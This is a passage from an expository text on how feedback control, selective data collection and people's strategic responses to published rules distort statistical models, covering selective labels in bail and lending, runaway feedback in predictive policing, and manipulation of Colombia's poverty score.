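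The response to a sudden disturbance is visible too, if the readings are frequent enough. Andersen notes that if a system recovers in 50 milliseconds, a device that takes a reading every 500 milliseconds will miss the recovery. If a house takes ten minutes to recover from an open window, hourly readings would usually miss the drop in temperature. Even frequent readings do not reveal every link. When Kennaway made the disturbance ten times faster than the controller's response, the output still had no correlation with the controlled variable.

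Interventions are more reliable. Setting the heater by hand replaces the thermostat's rule and leaves the heater's effect on the room intact, so each extra degree of heat warms the room by one degree. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes how this works in feedback loops generally. Changing the set point also works. When Kennaway varied it independently of the disturbance, the correlation between output and controlled variable rose from 0.002 to 0.718.

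Intervening on the controlled variable itself is harder. If an experimenter tries to warm the room, either the thermostat compensates or the added heat exceeds what it can offset, and then the heater is no longer operating normally. Kennaway describes how a candle placed next to a thermostat cools the rest of the room because the heater switches off. Someone who did not know about the thermostat might suspect that the heater has a sensor for candles.

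The same effect can help find controllers. An experimenter disturbs a variable that ought to respond. If it barely moves, the experimenter looks for something else that changes in the opposite direction. Kennaway credits this test to the psychologist William Powers.

Interventions can also expose a hidden path between genes. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, consider a gene A that affects gene C both directly and through gene B, with the two effects cancelling. Disabling A changes B but not C. With B already disabled, disabling A does change C, which reveals the direct effect. Their method assumes no feedback loops and no hidden common causes, so it suits compensating genes better than feedback controllers such as thermostats. They tested it on synthetic data.

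### Predictors trained on regulated data

Suppose an engineer trains a linear model to predict the room temperature from heater output and the weather station's reading. As calculated above, the heater and the weather each get a weight of 0.004 instead of 1. The model predicts about 20 degrees every time, and its typical error is 0.1 degrees, both in training and on new records from the same house.

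If the heater breaks on a day when it is 5 degrees outside, its output drops from 15 to 0. The model lowers its prediction by 15 × 0.004 = 0.06 degrees, to 19.94, while the room cools to 5. Removing the controller changes how room temperature depends on the weather, and no reweighting of the old records can correct for that.

The model can also fail while the heater still works. If the heater can add at most 30 degrees, it can't keep the room at 20 when the outdoor temperature falls below −10. At −15 the room is at 15 degrees, but the model still predicts about 20. This is an ordinary covariate shift, but −10 is three standard deviations below the mean, so 1,000 independent readings would include only one or two colder than that, too few for reweighting.

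The same error can occur in medicine. Suppose that, without monitoring, patients over seventy have a 20% risk of a complication and younger patients have a 5% risk. A hospital monitors its older patients closely enough to bring their risk down to 5%. Age and complications are then independent in its records, so a model trained on those records ignores age. At a hospital without the monitoring, the model would underestimate older patients' risk by a factor of four. An engineer could find the problem beforehand by testing the model on older patients who were not monitored, if the records include any.

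## Selection that ties the input distribution to the outcome rule

Feedback control links mechanisms by acting on the system it regulates. Selection can also link them in a data set, without anyone touching the system, by changing which cases are recorded. For example, a garage's records may include only cars that won't start.

### Two coins and a filter

Someone repeatedly flips two fair coins, X and Y, and writes down each pair of results. If both coins show 0, she keeps the record only with probability q. The four combinations are equally likely, so she keeps an average of 3 + q out of every four records. Two of these have X = 1, so P(X=1) = 2/(3+q). The other 1 + q have X = 0, and one of them has Y = 1, so P(Y=1|X=0) = 1/(1+q).

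| q | P(X=1) | P(Y=1 given X=0) | P(Y=1 given X=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The coins are fair and independent in every row, but lowering q changes both the input distribution and the outcome rule in her records. Each can also be calculated from the other. If the share of records with X = 1 is p, then P(Y=1|X=0) is p/(2(1−p)). An analyst who knew how the filter worked, but not q, could find p = 4/7 from the X column and calculate that Y is 1 in two thirds of the cases with X = 0.

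Reweighting fails here. A model trained on records with q = 0 learns to predict Y = 1 whenever X = 0, which is always correct in those records. When X = 1, as in two-thirds of the records, it is wrong half the time, so its total error is 33%. Half of the unfiltered flips have X = 0, so reweighting gives a predicted error of 25%, but the actual error is 50%.

Not all selection does this. In general,

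P(Y|X, kept) = P(Y|X) · P(kept|X,Y) / P(kept|X)

If the chance of keeping a case depends only on X, the last two terms cancel, and selection produces an ordinary covariate shift. For example, if a clinic records only patients over seventy, this does not change the risk it observes at each age over seventy, but recording only patients who got worse does change the observed risk.

### Sampling where high values are expected

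Mining companies drill most where they expect rich ore. Suppose half of a region has 2 grams of gold per tonne of rock and the other half has 6, so the average is 4. If a company drills three holes in the rich half for every one in the poor half, its samples average 5. The location is the input and the grade of ore is the outcome. The density of holes gives information about the grade, even in places where nobody has drilled, although drilling does not change the ore.

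Sampling is preferential when the choice of locations depends on the values there. *Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling* (Diggle, Menezes and Su, 2009) models this by making the density of samples at each place proportional to exp(βS), where S is the value there minus the average. If β is 0, sampling is independent of the values. If β is 2, a place one unit above average gets about 7.4 times as many samples as an average place.

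They simulated 500 surveys of 100 sites each with β = 2 and estimated the value at a fixed point with kriging, the standard method of interpolating between sites. The estimates were right on average when sites were chosen randomly, but about 1.05 too high when sites were chosen preferentially. The landscape's values had a standard deviation of 1.2. The typical error rose from about 0.4 with random sites to 1.5 with preferential ones.

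Diggle and colleagues then analysed lead pollution in Galicia, in northern Spain, measured in moss. A 1997 survey took 63 samples, with more of them where the surveyors expected lead levels to change steeply. A 2000 survey took 132 samples on a nearly regular grid. The fitted β for 1997 was −2.2, and a model without preferential sampling fitted much worse (p < 0.001). The negative sign means that the surveyors sampled less where lead was high. A place one standard deviation above the average got about 44% as many samples as an average place.

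That is the reverse of the mining case, and Diggle and colleagues found it counter-intuitive because the heavily sampled north is the more industrial half of the region. The 1997 data do support it, since lead was lower on average at the 47 northern sites than at the 16 southern ones. But the sign of β depends on letting average pollution differ between the two years. If they had assumed the same average in both, they would have needed a positive β to explain the higher readings in 1997.

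The correction raised the highest predicted concentration in 1997 from 6.0 to 7.7 micrograms per gram, and at one place it changed the prediction by 3.7. Diggle and colleagues assumed that the sampling density had the exponential form and that spatial variability was the same in both years. The second survey was very important because the 1997 data alone hardly determined β. The model slightly underestimated how clustered the 1997 sites were.

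When the choice of sampling sites is related to lead levels, the recommended approach is to find, where possible, a recorded variable that explains both, such as distance from a factory. Once the analysis includes that variable, the remaining variation in lead may be unrelated to where people sampled, in which case standard methods work again.

### Students who know what college is worth to them

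People often choose a treatment because they expect to benefit from it. Economists call this selection on gains, or essential heterogeneity. Suppose a year of college would raise the wages of half the population by 15% and lower those of the other half by 5%, and that everyone knows which group they are in. If only the first half attend, the average gain among students is 15%. If a subsidy raises attendance to 80%, the average falls to (50 × 15% − 30 × 5%)/80, or 7.5%. The share of people who attend and the average effect of attending change together because the subsidy brings in students whose wages fall, even though the effect on each person's wages is the same as before.

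Carneiro, Heckman and Vytlacil (2010), in *Estimating Marginal Returns to Education*, looked for this pattern among 1,747 white American men, about half of whom had attended college. They could not observe what each man expected to gain, so they used *instruments*, which are variables that affect whether someone goes to college and are assumed to affect his later earnings only in that way. Their instruments were local tuition, local earnings and unemployment at age 17, and whether the man's county had a four-year college when he was 14.

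From these and other background variables they estimated each man's probability of attending. Then they asked how average wages change as that probability rises slightly. If raising it from 20% to 21% increases average wages more than raising it from 80% to 81%, the men drawn in first gain more than those drawn in last. This gives a curve of returns against unobserved reluctance to attend. In a version that assumes bell-shaped distributions, the return to a year of college falls from about 29% for the keenest men to −16% for the most reluctant.

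| Group | Return per year, bell-curve model | Return per year, flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| All men in the sample | 6.7% | Not estimable |
| Men who attended | 14.3% | Not estimable |
| Men who did not attend | −0.7% | Not estimable |
| Men drawn in by a small cut in tuition | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Men drawn in if everyone's probability rises by the same number of points | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Men drawn in if everyone's probability rises by the same proportion | 3.6% | 1.5% |

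The last policy has the lowest return because it acts most on men who already had a high probability of attending, and those among them who still stayed away were unusually reluctant. Using the 14.3% return for current students, or the 9.5% from the standard instrumental-variable method, would greatly overestimate the return to such a policy.

The evidence for selection on gains is moderate. Tests of whether the curve is flat gave p-values between 0.035 and 0.122, depending on how flexible a curve Carneiro and colleagues allowed. They conclude from the 1.5% return that too many people go to college, but its standard error is 5.9 points, so the data are also compatible with a substantial return. The tests also require valid instruments. For example, tuition could be directly related to wages if it is higher where colleges are better, which is why they control for test scores and the mother's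 education. The method also assumes that a policy changes who attends college but not what college is worth to each person. A large expansion might violate this assumption by lowering the wages of all graduates.

### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

The college data record everyone's wage, but in other settings the decision determines whether there is an outcome to record at all. For example, a judge finds out whether a defendant returns to court only if she releases him before trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name in machine learning. In medicine it is called verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes. Doctors who send only some patients for a definitive test learn the true diagnosis only for those patients.

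Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases the 60 whose relatives come to court, and 10% of them later fail to appear. Of the other 40, 40% would have failed to appear if released. A model trained on the released defendants predicts 10% for anyone with such a record, but the rate for the whole group is 22%. The judge selected on something related to the outcome that nobody recorded, so no reweighting of the records can recover the 22%. Other people's decisions may also affect whose outcomes are observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that when a judge sets bail, release also depends on whether the defendant pays it.

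*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states that the records give an exact answer when the decision depends only on recorded information and randomness, and every type of case has some chance of release. Otherwise, the data only narrow the answer to a range.

Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid the first condition with a method called contraction, which exploits differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 700 of another 1,000. The algorithm then detains the 200 it ranks as riskiest among the lenient judge's 900, which leaves 700 people whose outcomes are known. If 50 of them failed to appear, compared with 70 of the strict judge's 700, the algorithm did better at the same release rate. The comparison is fair only if the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. The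 algorithm being evaluated must also detain everyone the lenient judge detained, because there are no outcomes for those 100 people. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also uses differences between judges as an instrument, much as Carneiro and colleagues used tuition, and trains a new model instead of only evaluating one.

Differences between judges don't reveal outcomes for defendants every judge would detain. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) fills in those outcomes by assuming that when experts consistently agree, they are right. That may be reasonable for experienced doctors, but it builds any prejudice the experts share into the training data. In neurological care, treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations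 of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgments of what would have happened to the other patients, and evaluates models separately on certain and uncertain cases.

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) trained models on the same bail data with several ways of filling in the missing outcomes, and the predictions differed substantially depending on the method. Weighting the released cases to resemble all defendants hardly changed the predictions. That could mean that the released defendants were representative, or that judges selected on factors missing from the data.

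A more cautious approach is to calculate the range of possible results. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues with the example of a microlender whose loan officers decide on applications. Where an officer approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, the repayment records show who was right. Where the officer refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved, nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid. There might be 100 such refusals among 1,000 applicants. On these cases, the algorithm made 100 more errors than the officers if all the applicants would have defaulted, and 100 fewer if all would have repaid. With both kinds of error counted equally, the difference in error rates is uncertain by 20 percentage points.

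Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can remove this uncertainty when the question is instead whether officers decide better with the algorithm's advice. Suppose each arm of the trial has 1,000 applicants. Officers without advice make 600 loans, of which 540 are repaid, and officers with advice make 650, of which 590 are repaid. Random assignment gives both arms about the same number of people who would repay, so the advised officers must have wrongly refused about 50 fewer of them, although nobody knows how many either group wrongly refused. This conclusion assumes that an applicant's outcome depends only on whether they get a loan, not on who made the decision or who else got a loan.

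A lender can also pay to narrow the range by granting some loans it would normally refuse. *Hidden Tails* (2026) ranks cases by how much uncertainty about the worst losses each would remove per unit of cost.

### Retraining on accepted cases

The problem gets worse when a model selects the cases that will train its successor. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which the population never changes. Every applicant would repay a loan. One in ten has x = 1 and the rest have x = −1. The bank scores applicants as θx, where θ must be between 0 and a maximum B, and lends to anyone whose score is at least 0.

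With data on everyone, the best value is θ = 0, because any positive θ makes 90% of applicants look less likely to repay. At θ = 0 the bank lends to everyone. If it starts from any positive θ, it lends only to applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ to B, and the bank keeps refusing 90% of good customers while its records show no errors. The example depends on a crude model that does not allow negative θ, but it proves that retraining on accepted cases is not guaranteed in general to end near the right model.

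Their correction keeps the rejected applicants in the training data. The bank sets a lower and an upper limit on each one's probability of repayment, and the training method guards against the worst case between them. In a single round, for a standard type of model, the trained model's distance from the one that full data would give is at most proportional to the share of applicants rejected times the average gap between the limits. Knowing each probability to within a range of 0.2 therefore makes the bound a fifth of what it would be with no knowledge. The limits 0 and 1 are always correct but give the weakest bound. Narrower limits need outside knowledge, or an assumption about how far repayment rates can drift from those of applicants accepted earlier.

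### Patrols that direct later patrols

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers, who then add new records from the places they visit. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop with an urn that holds a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day someone draws a ball, sends the only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

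When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the starting records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely in the long run. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, the split usually ends within about 5 points of 60:40. The officer never learns that the areas are the same, because the old records determine how often each area can produce new ones.

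When the rates differ, the area with more crime ends up with all the patrols. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. With equal numbers of balls, the next new ball belongs to B with probability 11/21, or 52.4%. Once B has 60% of the balls, the probability is 62.3%, and at 90% it is 90.8%. This probability is always higher than B's current share, so the share keeps rising towards 100%. A policy that allocated patrols in proportion to crime would send 52.4% of them to B.

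This long-run result can take a very long time to appear. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, the average drift takes about 14,000 records to bring B to 60%, and more than three trillion to bring it to 90%. With rates this close, old records and early luck matter far more to a real police force than the long-run outcome. The drift is faster when the rates differ more or when old records drop out of the data.

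Both were true when Ensign and colleagues simulated areas of Oakland using Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use. Lum and Isaac had earlier found a similar loop in a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system. Ensign and colleagues ran their simulation for 1,000 days, and each ball in the urn had a 1% chance of disappearing per round. Reports from residents dampen the effect because they arrive regardless of where the officer is. The last column below comes from Ensign and colleagues' formula for the case where reported and discovered crimes count equally.

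| Comparison | Busiest area's share of crime | Its share of patrols, discovered crimes only | Its share of patrols, reports included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest and second busiest area | 57% | 100% | 60% |
| Busiest and a randomly chosen area | 61% | 100% | 66% |

Reports remove most of the error in the urn model. In simulations of PredPol, however, Ensign and colleagues found that runaway feedback seemed to persist even with many reports.

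The proposed correction changes only the records fed into the software. Whenever an officer discovers a crime, the police discard the record with a probability equal to that area's share of patrols. If A gets 90% of the patrols and both areas have a crime rate of 10%, officers discover 90 crimes in A and 10 in B over 1,000 days. The police keep 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves 9 from each. If B's rate is 11%, the expected number kept from B is 9.9, so the ratio of kept records still matches the ratio of crime rates. Weighting each record by the inverse of the patrol share would also correct the ratio. With this filter, the simulated urn approached the true shares, and PredPol's predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around them.

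The filter works only if every area keeps some chance of a visit, since an area without patrols has no discovered crimes to keep. It also assumes that the crime rate does not respond to the patrols, and that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues regard the last assumption as one of the most crucial. Suppose two areas have equal drug use, but people in one use drugs outdoors, so officers discover a crime on 16% of visits there and 8% in the other area. The filter would correctly remove the effect of the patrols, but it would still send two thirds of the officers to the outdoor area.

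The same difficulty makes the loop hard to detect. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated patrols in Baltimore and found them less evenly spread across neighbourhoods after about a year than on the first day. A runaway loop would produce that pattern, but so would software correctly learning where crime is concentrated. Telling the two apart requires a measure of crime that does not depend on where officers patrolled.

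## People who respond to a known rule

The correction for patrol records assumes that crime does not respond to the patrols, but people do respond to many rules that affect them. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship estimated under one economic policy can change when the policy does, because people take the policy into account when they decide what to do. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

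### Spending and expected income

Suppose a consumer spends her *permanent income*, the amount she could afford to spend every year given what she expects to earn. This year she earns more than usual. She expects a fraction ρ of the difference to remain next year, ρ² the year after, and so on. At an interest rate of r, she spends this share of the extra income now:

r / (1 + r − ρ)

Let r be 0.05. If ρ is 0.9, an extra 100 this year means an extra 90 next year and 81 the year after. The whole series is worth 700 in today's money, which lets her spend 33 more every year. If ρ is 0.5, the series is worth 191 and she spends only 9 more a year.

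In records from the period when ρ was 0.9, people spend a third of any extra income. If the government then sent everyone a single payment of 100, the formula gives spending of 5 this year, because a single payment has ρ = 0. An economist relying on the old records could wrongly predict 33. The consumer's preferences have not changed, but P(spending | income) has, because it depends on the process that generates income. In a mechanised graph, this dependence is an edge from M_X to M_Y. Reweighting the old records does not help, since they all come from people who expected changes in income to last.

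In 1983, the econometricians Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined the condition under which such a forecast is safe. The joint distribution can be written as P(Y|X; a) · P(X; b), where a and b are the parameters of the two factors. X is *weakly exogenous* if the quantity of interest depends only on a, and the value of either parameter puts no limits on the other. X is *super-exogenous* if a also stays the same when a policy changes b. These requirements resemble the information and influence senses of mechanism independence. Income is not super-exogenous for the consumer, because a change in ρ from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the share she spends from 0.33 to 0.09.

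Economists can test mechanism independence by checking whether a relationship stayed constant while the process behind its inputs changed. Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the evidence in 1995 and found little empirical support for the Lucas critique. People may respond less than the theory predicts, or too slowly for the tests to detect. The critique shows that a response is possible, but its size has to be measured in each case.

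### A cutoff that everyone knows

In the consumer's case, the input process changes the outcome rule, but a published decision rule can also change the inputs. *Strategic classification*, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, studies people who alter their features to get a better decision from a classifier. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) describes it as a game in which the decision-maker first publishes a rule, and each person then chooses the change whose benefit most exceeds its cost.

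Imagine a lender whose applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants with scores of at least 0.5 would repay, and the others would not. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score costs 5 per unit, so nobody will raise their score by more than 0.2. If the lender announces a cutoff of 0.5, everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 raises their score to exactly 0.5.

The result depends on how applicants raise their scores. Some might open extra credit cards, which raises the score without making them more likely to repay. This is *gaming*, and the lender now misjudges 20% of applicants. Others might pay off old debts and become more likely to repay, which is *improvement*. If everyone improves, the lender judges every applicant correctly with the original cutoff.

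| Cutoff | How people raise their scores | Accepted | Would repay | Misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Gaming | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.7 | Gaming | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Improvement | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| 0.7 | Improvement | 50% | 50% | 0% |

A lender who expects gaming can raise the cutoff to 0.7. Applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 then move up to 0.7, and nobody below 0.5 finds the move worthwhile. The decisions are accurate again, but a fifth of all applicants, who would have repaid anyway, each spend 0.5 on average to reach the new cutoff. If raising a score makes someone a better borrower, the higher cutoff also discourages the people between 0.3 and 0.5, who would otherwise have become good borrowers.

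Hardt and colleagues showed that a decision-maker can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs are separable, meaning that the cost of a change is the value assigned to the new features minus the value assigned to the old ones. They also proved that this is not always possible for more general costs. They model every change as gaming.

### Why encouraging improvement requires causal knowledge

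Records alone often cannot show whether a change in behaviour would be gaming or improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) considers a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Suppose half of the applicants contribute, and 80% of contributors are skilled, compared with 30% of the others. If contributing builds skill and the company's rule persuades everyone to contribute, the skilled share rises from 55% to 80%. If skilled people just like contributing more, the share stays at 55% when everyone contributes, and the company can no longer use contributions to identify skilled applicants.

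Miller and colleagues define the improvement from a rule as the average outcome after people respond to it minus the average before. This difference is the causal effect of exposing people to the rule. They say the rule encourages improvement if the difference is positive and gaming otherwise.

Checking whether a rule uses only causes of the outcome is not enough to tell whether it encourages people to improve or to game it. One of their examples has the structure of a test where studying builds skill, skill raises the score, and the rule rewards only the score. Suppose each point is worth 1, and raising the score by one point through practice tests costs 1. Doing the same practice along with one unit of studying costs only 0.5 in total, because the two activities support each other. A student who only practises can gain at most 0.25 after costs, while one who does both gains 0.5, so the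 student studies and becomes more skilled.

Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the activities support each other. They assume that people take the indirect effects of their choices into account. For instance, mathematics courses improve a student's research ability, which improves her recommendation letters. Suppose each of these effects is one for one, and the squares of her efforts on courses and on letters add up to at most 1. Putting all her effort into the letters raises them by 1. Splitting her effort equally raises them by 1.41 and also raises her ability by 0.71. A rule that rewards only the letters can therefore encourage real improvement.

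Miller and colleagues prove that deciding what to reward takes causal knowledge. They use a *reduction*, which shows that a solution to one problem can be used to solve another. Suppose a procedure takes in records and a list of what each change costs people, then returns a rule that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. An analyst knows that open-source contributions and skill are directly linked, but not which causes which. She chooses skill as the outcome and sets the costs so that people can change their contributions at no cost but cannot change anything else. If contributions cause skill, a suitable rule exists and the procedure returns it. If skill causes contributions, changing contributions does not affect skill, so the procedure reports that no rule exists. Either result tells her which causes which. In a larger graph, she can find the direction of every link by running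 the procedure once per link.

Records alone generally cannot reveal these directions, so a procedure that always succeeds must use something else, such as an experiment or an assumption. The proof requires that every cause can be changed in some way that raises its effect on average. This fails if, for example, Y is X multiplied by random noise with an average of zero, because X then changes how widely Y varies but not its average.

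Miller and colleagues say their results show that designing for improvement is as demanding as causal inference, not that it is computationally hard. The theorem also concerns procedures that work on every problem, so a single employer could still reward the right thing by luck, without knowing why it worked.

### Learning causes from people's responses

People's responses to a rule can provide the missing causal evidence. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university whose records show that good grades and an expensive family car on the visit day both predict success. Suppose half of the applicants have both and half have neither, and that 80% of the first group and 40% of the second succeed. Because good grades and expensive cars always occur together, the university cannot separate their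 effects from these records.

If the university rewards expensive cars, some applicants will rent one. When half the applicants with poor grades do this, the success rate among applicants who arrive in expensive cars falls from 80% to 67%. The renters succeed no more often than other applicants with poor grades, so the new records show that cars do not affect success. Bechavod and colleagues prove that, for a linear relationship, periodically refitting the rule to all the accumulated data eventually recovers the true effect of each feature.

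This result holds only if people respond by changing their actual features. Someone who cheats on an exam does not learn the material, so their score is no evidence of whether learning would help. The model also assumes that changing one feature does not affect the others. Yan and colleagues allow such effects and can find the causal graph by announcing a series of rules, but they assume no hidden common causes and that people already know the graph. In either case, the institution makes some bad decisions while it learns.

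### Which shifts the rule causes

Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, work out how people's responses to a rule change the data. When the rule uses only features that do not affect the outcome, both P(X) and P(Y|X) change. People who move to a new value of X keep their old outcomes, so P(Y|X) at that value becomes an average over everyone who ended up there. In the lending example with gaming, everyone who originally scored 0.5 would have repaid, but after the rule a fifth of all applicants score 0.5 and almost none of them would repay.

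When people respond to a rule that uses only causes of the outcome, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) can stay the same. This ordinary covariate shift requires the causes in the rule to be independent of any unobserved causes. Otherwise, P(Y|X) changes even though everyone has really changed.

To see why, suppose musicians play well if and only if they are talented and practise. Half of all musicians are talented, but the records don't include talent. If 80% of those who practise are talented, then 80% of those who practise play well. When a new rule persuades everyone to practise, that figure falls to 50%. If practice had been independent of talent from the start, the figure would have been 50% before the rule too.

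Horowitz and Rosenfeld built a method that anticipates how people will respond and how their responses will affect their outcomes. They tested it on public data about card fraud and spam, and compared its accuracy with that of two simpler approaches.

| Method | Card fraud | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores people's responses | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Expects responses but assumes outcomes stay the same | 78.4% | 84.0% |
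| Expects responses and changes in outcomes | 86.6% | 92.4% |

On the spam data, the method that assumed fixed outcomes overestimated its accuracy, at about 91% instead of 84%. The researchers had included a feature that helps up to the levels seen in the original data and does harm beyond them, and this method's rule led people to exceed those levels. On the fraud data, the most accurate method left people worse off on average than the method that ignored their responses, because they put more effort into changing their features.

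These results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold. Horowitz and Rosenfeld simulated the responses, wrote the rule that determined the true outcomes, and set the costs so that about half of the people would move in the first round.

### Colombia's poverty score

Governments have published rules with far more at stake. In the 1990s, Colombia began to use a household census to decide who could receive subsidised health insurance. Interviewers asked about matters such as housing, education and income, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families qualified if they scored 47 or below. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records for about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003.

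The central government gave local officials the formula some time after July 1997. From 1998, the number of people with each score dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew over time. Nationally representative surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain from a low score, showed no such drop. Camacho and Conover also calculated how many of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score, and found no jump at 47. The 1999 recession could have made more families poor, but it would not have moved them to one side of a cutoff.

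Most of the changes seem to have happened in government offices. The recorded scores generally matched the recorded answers, so someone had probably changed the answers before the computer calculated the scores. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods had the same interview date, the same supervisor, the same score of 31, and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey.

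They roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. Three million is about a third of the number of people who should have qualified. If the other scores were correct, about one in four people below the cutoff should not have qualified. A low score had therefore become a weaker sign of poverty, because officials had altered some families' answers without those families becoming any poorer.

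The timing is strong evidence that releasing the formula made this possible, but there is no comparison group because every municipality was eligible to receive it. The strategic-classification model only partly describes the event, because many of those who responded were officials, not the people being scored. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which fits the idea that politicians exchanged eligibility for votes. A model of how hard it is for a family to change its answers would have left out this motive.

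Colombia kept the formula secret for its second census, which began in 2003, but Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating that census too.

### Phones in Kenya

Camacho and Conover could not choose who saw the formula, but Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight could in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). In their experiment, 1,557 people in Kenya installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app resembled those of lenders that use phone records to judge who will repay.

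Björkegren and colleagues first measured how hard it was for people to change their behaviour. In some weeks, the app paid participants to do more of one thing, such as sending texts or making calls, and the researchers inferred the difficulty from how much people responded. Texting was much easier to change than calling, and outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones. They also estimated that gaming was at least 2.5 times easier for the tenth of people who found it easiest than for the tenth who found it hardest.

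They then used these costs to design a rule that allows for gaming. In their model, a person whose usual behaviour is x₀ responds to a rule with weights β by changing their behaviour to x₀ + C⁻¹β, where C describes the costs. The standard method picks the weights that best predict the outcome from x₀, while the robust method picks the weights that best predict it from the changed behaviour.

For example, the standard rule for recognising high earners deducted 0.395 US cents for every text a person sent. At the measured cost, that would lead someone to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted 0.107 cents, which would lead to about 3 fewer.

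In the test, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings in a week if the app guessed that they had a particular characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned them to the standard or the robust rule, and either showed them the rule or kept it secret. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in dollars, pooled over predictions of income, intelligence and phone activity.

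| Rule | No reward | Reward, secret rule | Reward, published rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.70 | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Robust | 3.75 | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, while publishing the robust rule raised its error by 13%. The published robust rule had an error 8% higher than the secret standard rule, and this is the comparison that matters to a lender whose regulators ask it to publish its rule.

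The experiment is good evidence that people game a published rule and that measuring their costs helps. It is weaker evidence of how well a robust rule would work in lending. The average payment was about $3 a week, and even the best rules made errors larger than that. A three-feature model of income explained less than 2% of the variation between people, and each published rule had only 216 to 252 weekly observations across all outcomes. The participants also knew they were in an experiment with small stakes.

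People can also respond without an app or formula. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey.

### When costs are uncertain or unequal

The simplest version of strategic classification assumes that the decision-maker knows what it costs people to change. In the lending example, a lender who expects a cost of 5 per unit sets the cutoff at 0.7. If the real cost is 10, people can move only 0.1, and the lender rejects everyone between 0.5 and 0.6, who would have repaid. If the real cost is 2.5, people can move 0.4, and the lender accepts everyone from 0.3 upwards, including the 20% of applicants between 0.3 and 0.5, who will not repay.

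According to Podimata, Elan and Nir Rosenfeld showed the same for linear classifiers. Choosing a rule for a single assumed cost gives no useful guarantee unless that cost is exactly right. They instead choose the rule with the smallest worst-case error over a range of possible costs. If the lender knows only that the cost lies between 5 and 10, a cutoff of 0.65 keeps the error to at most 5%.

Experts can help narrow the range. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for changing their phone use. The costs implied by these predictions correlated at 0.75 with the measured costs but were too low overall. A lender that relied on the predictions would probably know which features to distrust but would set its cutoffs too high.

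When the cost of raising a score differs between applicants, better estimates cannot remove all of the lender's mistakes. If half of the applicants have a cost of 5 and half a cost of 10, no single cutoff is right for both groups, and the lender will misjudge at least 5% of applicants. With a cutoff of 0.7, all of the mistakes fall on good borrowers with the higher cost.

Decisions can also become more accurate when meeting a rule costs some people more than others. Suppose a certificate has no connection to repayment, and nobody currently has one. It costs good borrowers 0.5 to obtain and bad borrowers 2, while a loan is still worth 1. If the lender requires the certificate, only good borrowers get it, so the rule makes it a perfect predictor of repayment, a relationship that was not in the original records. This is the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, and Björkegren and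 colleagues found a similar effect in some of their simulations.

### When people do not know the rule

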